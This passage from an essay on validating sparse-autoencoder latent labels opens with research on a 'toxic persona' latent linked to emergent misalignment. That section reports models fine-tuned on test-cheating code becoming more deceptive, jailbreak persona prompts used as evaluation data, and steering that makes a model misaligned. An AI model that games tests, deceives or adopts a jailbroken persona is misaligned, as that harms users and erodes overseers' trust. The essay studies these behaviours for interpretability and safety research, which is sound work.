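The latent with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking from step 2, so they call it #10. To check whether the search depended on having prompts already known to bring out the bad behaviour, they ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent #10 came 58th out of 2.1 million, so someone reading down the list would still have reached it fairly soon.

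They based the label on five kinds of evidence. In a collection of web text, the passages that activated the latent most strongly were mostly quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, quotes some of these characters, including captured German airmen laughing about wartime attacks, a schemer in fan fiction who plans to trap someone into marriage, and a character promoting a system for seducing women.

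In a collection of chatbot conversations, the examples that activated the latent most strongly were jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) or passages that users had flagged as offensive. The tokens with the highest logit weights included "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When the researchers amplified the latent, the model wrote like a comically evil character.

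The remaining evidence came from a test on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A language model, o3-mini, labeled the prompts that told the chatbot to adopt a rule-breaking persona. The researchers then measured how well the latent's highest activation on each prompt separated these persona jailbreaks from the other prompts. The AUROC was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. They concluded that the latent represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than one particular trait.

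Adding the latent's decoder vector to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

Each piece of evidence for the label leaves some room for doubt. The researchers note that the latent's strongest activations often don't fall on the most telling words, so the highlighted tokens don't help much in interpreting it. The latent seems to track a property of a whole passage, and a passage has many properties, so it is hard to tell which one. The list of top tokens also includes "/car", "allot" and "freeing", which don't obviously fit the label.

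The label also combines two ideas, toxicity and persona, and the evidence is better for toxicity. The strongest web examples include a news story about awards for the year's most sexist public remarks, which quotes offensive statements but whose author isn't playing an offensive character. The strongest chat examples include offensive jokes and requests to make a passage more offensive. "Offensive or cruel statements" would cover these examples at least as well as "toxic persona". The researchers' one-line description of the latent is "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", and the shorter account calls it the "misaligned persona" latent.

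The jailbreak test is the best evidence for the persona half of the label, because it compares persona jailbreaks with other attempts to break the rules. But o3-mini counted a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if it described a transgressive persona in detail, so a latent for vivid descriptions of rule-breaking would also score well. These prompts are probably also longer, and a latent's highest activation tends to increase with the number of tokens. The ordinary instructions don't help separate these possibilities, because few of them would ask the model to play a character.

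A set of prompts like those for the invented flood latent would be more decisive:

| Prompt | Toxic persona | Offensive statements | Any assigned persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a cruel villain who speaks politely | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Play a kindly sea captain | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A court record listing offensive remarks | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Another reading is that the latent responds to something broader than malice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheated on its tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their misalignment measure, but latent #10 was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest code. The latent was also more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, and the cheating model did become more deceptive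 on other tests. But the same results would appear if the latent partly tracked dishonest or careless work, so it remains unclear what the latent represents.

Later work supports the general picture more than the exact label. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning on bad data amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with the latents that affected behaviour, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. This suggests that similar latents arise in other models. The evidence is weaker than the match between the two Arabic latents, because it concerns a group of related latents rather than one counterpart with the same activation pattern. It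 also doesn't show which of the rival labels is right, because stories about villains contain both a character and cruel acts.

The latent doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment either. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other latents become less active after the harmful fine-tuning, and that reactivating some of them can restore good behaviour.

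### Checks, labour and selection

The evidence for the three labels compares as follows:

| | Arabic script | "Board" by induction | Toxic persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Proxy, across all activation levels | Proxy, across all activation levels | AUROC on prompts, mainly jailbreaks |
| Sensitivity | Correlation with proxy; sample of misses | All 68 misses in a million tokens | No direct count of missed texts |
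| Effect on output | Logit weights, removal, forced activation | Logit weights, removal | Logit weights, adding and subtracting the direction |
| Cause of activation | Not traced | One head copying earlier "board" tokens | Not traced |
| Other models | One close counterpart | Induction latents in several models | Related latents in four models |

Much of the difference comes from the concepts. A program can recognise Arabic characters or a repeated pair of tokens, so the researchers could count errors over millions of tokens, but nobody has a similar rule for a toxic persona. A language model could rate texts from the latent's whole activation range, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and could search ordinary text for toxic characters that the latent misses. But both tests would depend on how the model interprets "persona", the part of the label in dispute.

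Which checks are useful also depends on where the latent is in the model. The "board" latent is in the last layer and the Arabic latent is in a one-layer model, so their logit weights describe most of their effect. The "not a neuron" check suits the Arabic latent because its SAE was trained on MLP neuron activations, but it would show little for a residual stream latent such as #10.

Bricken and colleagues credit at least seven people with analysing latents in detail, and others with building the dashboards, plots and removal tools. The study of the "board" latent took much less work, partly because such tools already existed. Kissane and colleagues trained the SAE overnight on one graphics processor, and every experiment took less than an hour of computing. The slow part was reading the 68 misses, inspecting the false positives and inventing prompts for the rival labels.

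The investigation of the toxic persona latent was mostly automated. Even with one answer per prompt, testing 1,000 latents on 44 prompts requires 44,000 answers, and trying 15 strengths for each of the 40 finalists requires another 26,400. A language model graded the answers, and the labels came from a mix of human reading and automatic descriptions. The investigation was therefore thorough about which latents affect behaviour, but much less thorough about what each one represents.

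None of the three latents was chosen at random. Bricken and colleagues picked theirs because it had a simple proxy. Kissane and colleagues chose the "board" latent to illustrate induction, though their search for related latents shows that it isn't rare. They also inspected 30 random latents from the same SAE and judged 83% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 94%. To count as interpretable, a latent needed a clear pattern in its top 20 texts and in weaker examples, a much easier standard than the one the "board" latent met.

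Wang and colleagues chose #10 for its effect on behaviour, so it was certain to have some effect in the original model, and the size of that effect may be slightly overestimated because it was the largest of many. However, the search didn't use the activating texts. If #10 were an arbitrary direction that happened to disrupt the model, there would be no reason for its strongest examples to be cruel characters and jailbreaks. The match between these texts and the latent's effect is good evidence that it has something to do with malicious speech or behaviour, even if "persona" turns out to be the wrong word for it.

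## How do interpreters reach wrong or over-broad labels?

The label "toxic persona" fits most of the evidence for its latent, but "offensive or cruel statements" also fits much of it. A few common mistakes lead interpreters to loose labels like this one, or to wrong ones. Researchers documented two of the clearest cases in neurons, before SAEs became popular, but the same mistakes affect latents.

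### Generalising from a few texts

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real values. About 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or more. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of these labels at random and tested each in two ways:

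- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on them.
- The researchers searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fitted the label.

The researchers checked the results by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous sentences. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons fitted the labels. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here. Among the labels that GPT-4 rated most highly, those with higher ratings did not perform better.

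An interpreter who sees a few examples can easily extend the label to the whole category they belong to. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled "color-related words", responded to a violet and pink sky but not to magenta flowers. An SAE latent for "Hates" in film titles, described in *SAEExplainer*, had earlier been mislabelled in the same way, as third-person singular verbs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends writing labels that hold for a broader set of activating texts, which means showing the labeller more than the top few.

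### Tests that can only confirm

Suppose an interpreter believes that the invented flood latent represents "river names" and checks by looking for more texts that activate it. Every new text will contain the name of a river. To discover the mistake, the interpreter would need texts that name a river outside a flood report, but the search will never return them because they don't activate the latent. This is confirmation bias, and it can happen even when the interpreter reads the examples carefully.

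The standard automatic score can also miss labels that are too broad. OpenAI's researchers calculated it from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label can lose points only if one of the random texts mentions 2001. If one text in 1,000 does, there is about a 0.5% chance that the sample includes one, so the label will almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

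Tests for SAE latents still often work this way. Karvonen and colleagues score a label on 14 texts: two that activate the latent most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. In the "2001" example, ten random texts raise the chance of catching the error to only about 1%. A judge who answered "inactive" for every text would usually get ten of the 14 right (71%), so even fairly high accuracy may be weak evidence that the label is right.

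### Labels that fit almost anything

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a good example of an over-broad label. One latent was active on the commas and the words "said in a statement" in a sentence about a San Francisco politician. A language model labelled it "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Almost every English paragraph has a prepositional phrase, yet the paper reports that this label scored 0.84 on picking out activating texts and 0.76 on picking out the active words within them.

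The first score averages the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. A judge who took "prepositional phrases" literally would accept nearly everything and score about 0.5. The judge probably relied on the narrower part of the label, speech attribution, and the label may have needed only that part.

A balanced test, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, also makes a broad label look better than it is. Suppose a label fits every text that activates a latent and 20% of the texts that don't. A judge who applied the label correctly would score (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. But if the latent is active on one text in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 texts would include about 100 that activate it and 20,080 that fit the label. More than 99% of the texts that fit the label would not activate the latent.

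Vague wording makes a label hard to refute, because someone who favors the label can respond to a failed test by choosing another reading. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks.

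### Looking for near misses

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatically written labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. To catch these errors, they looked for counterexamples among sentences that are similar to a latent's activating texts but don't activate it.

For the flood latent, one such sentence might be "The Severn is popular with anglers". Anyone using the label "river names" would predict that the latent is active there, but it isn't, so the label fails. A random sentence about pianos would have supported the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in a blog post on automatic labelling that random counterexamples are weak evidence that a label is precise and, like Ma and his co-authors, suggests near neighbours as a harder test.

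Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed how labels are written. Their labels have separate components, so if a latent responds to two things, the label can describe each one instead of using a vague phrase that covers both. A tree-based procedure then refines the label over repeated rounds. They report that the new format and the procedure both improved explanations, and that the harder negatives exposed biases in existing interpretation methods.

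Scores depend heavily on which negatives a study uses. Suppose a label wrongly fits one random text in 1,000 but half of all near misses. A scorer using that label would reject all ten of ten random negatives nearly every time, but only about five of ten near misses. A revised label that scores 0.8 on near misses may therefore be much better than an older label that scores 0.9 on random text.

Some counterexamples arise because the latent has poor sensitivity, meaning it sometimes fails to fire on text that fits a good label. The interpreter has to read the counterexamples before narrowing the label, or the label will gradually become a list of exceptions.

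### Patterns that belong to the dataset

A consistent pattern in the texts that most activate a latent can reflect the dataset they were drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They ran about 625,000 sentences through the model, taken from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia sentences, and novels. BERT gives each sentence a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the vector as a neuron.

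The sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 differed by dataset. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. An interpreter who saw only one of these lists would have had grounds for a confident label.

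To find out how common this was, the researchers gave two annotators sets of ten sentences and had them look for a pattern in each set. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for a neuron, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction in the vector space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not which kind of set they were reading.

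| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Patterns were as easy to find for random directions as for neurons, so finding one in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most was no evidence that the neuron was special. The pattern also usually changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

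Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset need not resemble those in another. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along a direction are often about the same thing. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

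The neurons still had some meaning. The researchers split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and measured how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance alone would produce a steady trend in one dataset just 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never.

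Unlike a BERT neuron, an SAE latent is zero on most text, so it may have no activating examples in some datasets. That makes the mistake of relying on one dataset easier to notice but doesn't remove it. If a news collection mentions rivers only when they flood, a river latent's top examples there will fit both "rivers" and "river floods". Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

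*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries with some random parts scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained SAEs (0.87 against 0.90). This fits what Heap and colleagues found with randomly initialised networks.

### Choosing the most striking latents

An interpreter who searches a whole dictionary for latents that match a concept is running thousands of tests at once. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents, none related to sarcasm, and a researcher tests whether each is more active on sarcastic texts. With a 1% false positive rate, about 160 latents will pass by chance, and the best of them will look very convincing.

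If 40 of the latents do track sarcasm and the test detects 32 of them, the researcher has about 192 findings, of which about 160 (83%) are false. When the researcher repeats the test on new texts, only one or two of the 160 chance findings should pass again, along with about 26 of the 32 real ones. Most of the second list is therefore genuine, provided the new texts played no part in the first selection.

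Reading dashboards has the same problem, although nobody calculates a significance level. If two readers see a pattern in 14% of sets of random sentences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did, then 16,000 meaningless dashboards would yield about 2,200 apparent patterns. The random patterns in their study fit about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with about seven for neurons, so requiring a pattern to fit most of the examples would remove some of the random ones.

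Statistical methods can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are due to chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one of these methods to an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and made an artificial copy of each, called a knockoff.

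A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but no connection of its own with the answer. The procedure trains one classifier on all 512 latents and all 512 copies, then calculates for each latent

W = size of the latent's weight − size of its copy's weight

If a latent is irrelevant, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. Enkhbayar aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%, which set the cut-off at 0.158, and 129 latents exceeded it. At most 11 latents could therefore have had values of −0.158 or below, because (1 + 11) / 129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise the estimate to 10.1%.

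Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the second claim doesn't follow. A latent for commas or the names of actors can be genuine and have nothing to do with sentiment. A latent that does track sentiment may also fail the test if another latent supplies the same information. It is also unclear whether latents with strongly negative values are "misleading", as Enkhbayar suggests, because the method should produce some of these by chance.

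The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-curve approximation, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The study covers one layer of one small model, and its classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training sentences. The method is still useful because it gives a researcher a shorter list with a stated error rate, but someone would have to work out what each of the 129 latents represents.

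Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* replaces the correlation with an intervention, comparing the model's behaviour with and without each latent. The method controls the false discovery rate across a large dictionary, even if researchers stop collecting data whenever they like. With an ordinary test, checking the result after every batch and stopping as soon as it looks significant produces too many false positives.

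### Predictions, blinding and new texts

Writing down what a label predicts before testing it prevents an interpreter from reinterpreting the label afterwards. In Dunefsky and colleagues' labelling test, the two failed guesses were easy to recognise as too narrow because the researchers had committed to them before reading any text. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody labelled the same latents without this precaution.

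It also helps to write down more than one hypothesis. SAGE, an automated agent from Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), proposes several explanations for a latent, designs an experiment for each, and keeps, refines or rejects them. The experiments include sentences on which the latent should be inactive. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes a similar agent for latents in Gemma 2 2B, with tools for finding the boundary of a concept and for sampling the whole activation range. This agent can score its own labels as it works, so researchers need to test its final label on texts it hasn't used.

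The new texts also have to differ enough from the ones used to write the label. If a collection contains many copies of one press release, some will be in the test set, and any label based on the release will pass. Tian and colleagues checked their generated texts for copying by measuring overlaps that ended at the activating tokens. A generated text and a real example shared at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples, so the language model wasn't just copying long passages.

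The case for blinding is stronger. In the BERT study, blinding kept the annotators from simply finding patterns where they expected them, and the hidden random sets showed how often they saw patterns that weren't there. Tian and colleagues hid genuine examples and unrelated texts in their human check, which similarly showed that the judges didn't approve of everything.

### Stating what the label covers

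A label is easier to test when its limits are explicit. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) find ordinary-language labels vague and inconsistent, and propose describing latents in a structured language instead. Huang and colleagues had suggested something similar for neurons, perhaps using a programming language, but acknowledged that people would need training to read such labels.

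A plain English label can be testable if it includes the conditions under which it applies. "River names in English flood reports, at activations above 2" is clumsy, but readers can tell what evidence would contradict it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that dashboards should show what fraction of a latent's activations falls in each interval. Readers would then know if the clean examples in the highest intervals made up only 0.4% of the latent's activations.

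This much care isn't always necessary. Huang and colleagues accept that the GPT-4 labels can help researchers explore hypotheses about a model, but object to relying on them for decisions without knowing their error rates. Someone looking for latents about floods can search thousands of rough labels, open 20 dashboards and discard 15 of them in an afternoon. The search will still miss flood latents with bad labels, so it can't show that the dictionary has no others.

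*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that whether a label is good enough depends on how people would use the latent. A label based on the strongest examples may be good enough for holding a latent at ten times its maximum to change the model's behaviour. It isn't good enough for shutting a model down whenever its "code error" latent is too active, because that latent is also active on many things that aren't errors in code.

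## How far do independent interpreters agree?

A second interpreter can catch some mistakes that blinding and written predictions don't prevent. If two people study the same latent separately and describe it differently, at least one description is wrong or incomplete.

People can agree on whether a latent is interpretable, what it means, or which new texts will activate it. Two readers of the invented flood latent's dashboard might both call it interpretable, but one might label it "river names" and the other "floods". Both would expect a report of the Severn bursting its banks to activate it, but only the first would expect a fishing report from the Severn to do so. Most human studies of SAE latents concern agreement on whether a latent is interpretable, and several couldn't measure agreement at all.

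### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is misleading when raters give the same answer most of the time. Suppose two raters judge 100 latents, each calls 90 of them interpretable, and they agree on 84:

| | Second rater: interpretable | Second rater: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: interpretable | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First rater: not | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If each rater had picked 90 latents at random, both would have said "interpretable" about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "not" about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone therefore gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

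kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters each judged 90 of 100 latents interpretable and agreed on 84 of the 100, but at those rates they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each rater rejected ten latents, but they had only two of those in common. If each had judged 50 latents interpretable, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

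Kappa is also unstable when nearly all the answers are the same. Two more agreements in the table would double kappa to 0.22. A study of agreement therefore needs many doubtful latents as well as clear ones.

In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. They agreed on 92% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions. After correcting for chance agreement, kappa is about 0.70 for neurons but about zero for random directions, meaning that annotators agreed on the random sets about as often as they would have by chance. These kappa values are rough because the samples are small.

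### Studies that can't measure agreement

In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, which included the Arabic-script latent, the blinded annotator was one of the researchers and had helped to write the scoring rubric. The annotator formed an interpretation of each latent or neuron and then gave points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the highlighted tokens fitted it (0–5)
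- how well the tokens with high logit weights fitted it (0–3)
- whether any tokens that didn't fit had clearly smaller weights (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0–3)

The maximum score is 14, because a latent with full marks for its logit weights has no misfits and can't earn the extra point. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so a stricter or more lenient reader would probably have found a large gap too. But up to six of the 14 points are for the annotator's confidence and the specificity of the interpretation, and a second reader might have been equally confident of a different interpretation.

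Kissane and colleagues had two raters, both authors, who judged the latents together, so each latent has only one verdict and agreement between the raters can't be calculated.

In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study of Gated SAEs, five raters judged 150 latents from one model, and seven judged 192 from another. The raters saw the latents in random order without knowing which SAE each came from. For each latent, they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable, and typed an explanation if they had one. The numbers work out to one rating per latent, so no two raters judged the same one.

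Similarly, in the later JumpReLU study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total, and the analysis compared SAE designs, not raters. Raters in the Gated study judged whether a latent had an explanation, particularly for its strongest examples, while those in the JumpReLU study judged whether it was mostly monosemantic across its whole activation range. A latent could easily meet the first standard but not the second, so the percentages from the two studies aren't comparable.

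Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers, rather than researchers, to rate interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 52.8 for random SAE latents and 32.6 for random neurons. These averages do not show how much the raters agreed. If one person rated two latents 90 and 15 and another rated them 15 and 90, the average would still be 52.5.

The studies are still suited to their purpose, which was to compare SAEs with neurons or with each other. The Gated study, for example, paired each rater's verdict on a Gated latent with the same rater's verdict on an ordinary latent from the same layer, so a strict rater would lower both scores. With "no" counted as 0 and "yes" as 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. But the comparison doesn't show how much to trust one rater's verdict on one latent.

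The JumpReLU study could have measured agreement between its five raters by having them all judge the same 20 extra latents, which would have added only 100 ratings to the 405. Because the raters also typed explanations, comparing their explanations for those latents would have shown how often people describe a latent in the same way.

### Do people find the same latents interpretable?

To measure agreement, Paulo and Belrose used their intruder test, in which a person picks out the one excerpt that doesn't activate the latent. Two people took the test on 40 latents, with only three to five questions per latent. Their accuracies correlated at 0.87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracies correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

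The human correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high for scores based on only four questions per latent. If latents' true accuracies averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a four-question score would have a random error of about 20 points, and the scores of two equally able people who answered different questions would have a correlation of only about 0.6. The two people may therefore have answered the same questions and agreed partly because some questions were easier than others. The 40 latents may also have been unusually varied. Either way, the result is good evidence that people find many of the same latents clear, but 0.87 is probably too high an estimate for a new set of questions.

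Whether a latent counts as interpretable also depends partly on the test. Across 56 latents, human accuracy on the intruder test had a correlation of 0.69 with an automatic score in which a model uses a written label to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent, and 0.50 with one in which it judges whole excerpts. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human scores, and some may come from latents whose pattern people can see but the label doesn't capture.

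### Do people accept the same interpretation?

Of these studies, *From Input to Output* measures agreement most carefully. Two researchers experienced with SAEs judged the AI agent's interpretations of 40 latents without seeing the agent's scores or each other's answers. Each interpretation described what activates the latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. The researchers rated how plausible the connection was from 1 to 5. They also classed the input and output meanings as equivalent, different but connected (a "shift"), or unconnected (a "break").

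*From Input to Output* reports a weighted kappa of 0.841 for the plausibility ratings. Weighted kappa here weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. For example, if the squared difference between two raters averaged 0.4, and chance would give 2.5, the weighted kappa would be 1 − 0.4 / 2.5 = 0.84.

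When the researchers counted ratings of 4 or 5 as a pass, the two people agreed on 37 of the 40 latents, for an ordinary kappa of 0.826. The researchers had deliberately sampled latents with low, middle and high scores from the agent. If both people had passed 90% of the latents, as in the toy example, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58.

Leaving borderline cases out of a sample can raise measured agreement. Liu and Deng report an average kappa of 0.83 between a language model and their three-part test for readable logit weights, but they included only latents that passed all three parts or failed all three. The comparison involved no human judges, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between people.

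The two researchers agreed less about how a latent's input and output meanings were related. They gave the same answer for 28 of the 40 latents (70%), a kappa of 0.576. With so few latents, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The observed agreement and kappa imply that chance agreement was about 29%. If the researchers had used the three categories in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least 33%, so their proportions must have differed. They evidently had somewhat different ideas of what counts as a shift or a break, which clearer definitions might fix.

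This affects the finding that a latent's input and output meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases, which a language model classified using the same three categories. That figure would hardly change if the two people mostly disagreed about whether a case was a shift or a break, because both count as "not equivalent", but it could change a lot if they disagreed about what counts as equivalent.

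The two people read interpretations that the agent had already written, so even the high kappa for plausibility doesn't mean they would have interpreted the latents in the same way. Accepting a reasonable description is much easier than arriving at it independently, and both people can find an interpretation plausible even when a better one exists.

### Do people predict the same activations?

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited three people at a university, with high-school-level English, and gave them activating texts for 30 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, each person wrote a one-sentence label describing what activated it, then used that label to predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same task with its own labels.

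The model's predictions matched those of the three people 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues compared each person only with the model, but any two of the people must have agreed on at least 94% of their predictions if all three judged the same 450 texts, which seems likely from the percentages. The two who differed most from the model did so on 3.3% and 2.4% of the texts, so they could have differed from each other on at most 5.7%.

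Chance explains little of the 97.3% agreement between people and the model. If each marked four of every 15 texts as activating, they would agree 61% of the time by chance, and 97.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.93. Their scores for individual latents matched less closely, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.86. This is partly because most scores were high and one wrong prediction out of 15 changes a score by nearly seven points.

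This is encouraging, since the people had little reason to share a researcher's habits and wrote their labels themselves. But predictions can agree even when labels don't, particularly if the new texts are easy. In an invented test, one person has labelled the flood latent "river names" and another has labelled it "floods":

| Texts | Number | Predictions from "river names" | Predictions from "floods" |
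|---|---|---|---|
| Flood reports that name a river | 4 | Active | Active |
| Unrelated texts | 11 | Inactive | Inactive |
| Fishing reports that name a river | 5 | Active | Inactive |
| Flood reports that name no river | 5 | Inactive | Active |

The two people agree on all of the first 15 texts, where kappa is 1, but on none of the last ten, so across all 25 they agree 60% of the time and kappa falls to 0.13. A study of agreement needs texts like the last ten to find out whether people who make the same predictions on other texts have the same concept in mind.

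### Comparing labels in people's own words

None of these studies compared labels that two people wrote independently for the same latent, although this kind of agreement matters most when researchers publish a label. One difficulty in making this comparison is deciding when two labels match.

Marks and colleagues published short labels that an expert on their team had written for hundreds of latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 of these labels and found only 235 different ones. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents in two models. If two interpreters both gave a latent this label, the match would rarely be due to chance, but they might still mean different things. In notes on latents with this label, the expert mentions algebra, several languages, and predicting words such as "are".

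Different wording can also hide agreement. The expert labelled 18 latents "promotes plural verbs", 14 "predicts plural verbs" and nine "promotes plural verb forms". Comparing the wording would count these as three different labels, although the same person wrote them all and may well have meant the same thing each time.

McCann argues that a label shared by many latents fails to identify any of them, and proposes dividing a label's score by the number of latents that share it. That goes too far, because a label can be true of 101 latents, and some repetition is to be expected when many of these latents came from research on similar grammatical questions. McCann's more useful proposal is to take two latents that are often active on the same texts, find texts that activate only one of them, and check whether a judge can use a label to tell which latent each text activates.

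Researchers could use the same method to compare human interpreters. Each would write a label, and someone who hadn't seen the latent would use that label to predict activations on these difficult texts. Two labels would count as equivalent if they led to the same predictions, even if their wording differed.

### Agreeing on the same mistake

Interpreters can agree on a wrong label. If ten people read the flood latent's dashboard and all wrote "river names", they would agree perfectly, but the label would still be too broad. They would all have missed the same fishing reports because they saw the same examples. An automatic label at the top of the dashboard could make this worse by suggesting the same idea to everyone.

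Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. If two people read its top sentences from Quora and two others read those from novels, each pair could agree on a label and seem to confirm it, even though the other pair's evidence contradicts it.

Agreement between two interpreters is better evidence when they work from different samples and can't see any automatic label. Ideally the samples come from different datasets, because a quirk of one dataset is then unlikely to mislead both people. If they disagree, comparing their samples may reveal a condition that belongs in the label.

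Who the interpreters are also matters. Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the intruder test themselves. The annotator in Anthropic's study was also an author, as were both of Kissane and colleagues' raters. Blinding can stop authors from favouring their own method, but it can't remove the assumptions and vocabulary that colleagues share. Two researchers who have studied induction are more likely both to recognise it in a latent and to see it where it isn't.

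Independent interpreters can also make the same mistake. Two people who couldn't decode base64 would probably both have called Anthropic's third base64 latent uninterpretable, and neither would have discovered that it responds to base64 strings that decode to text.
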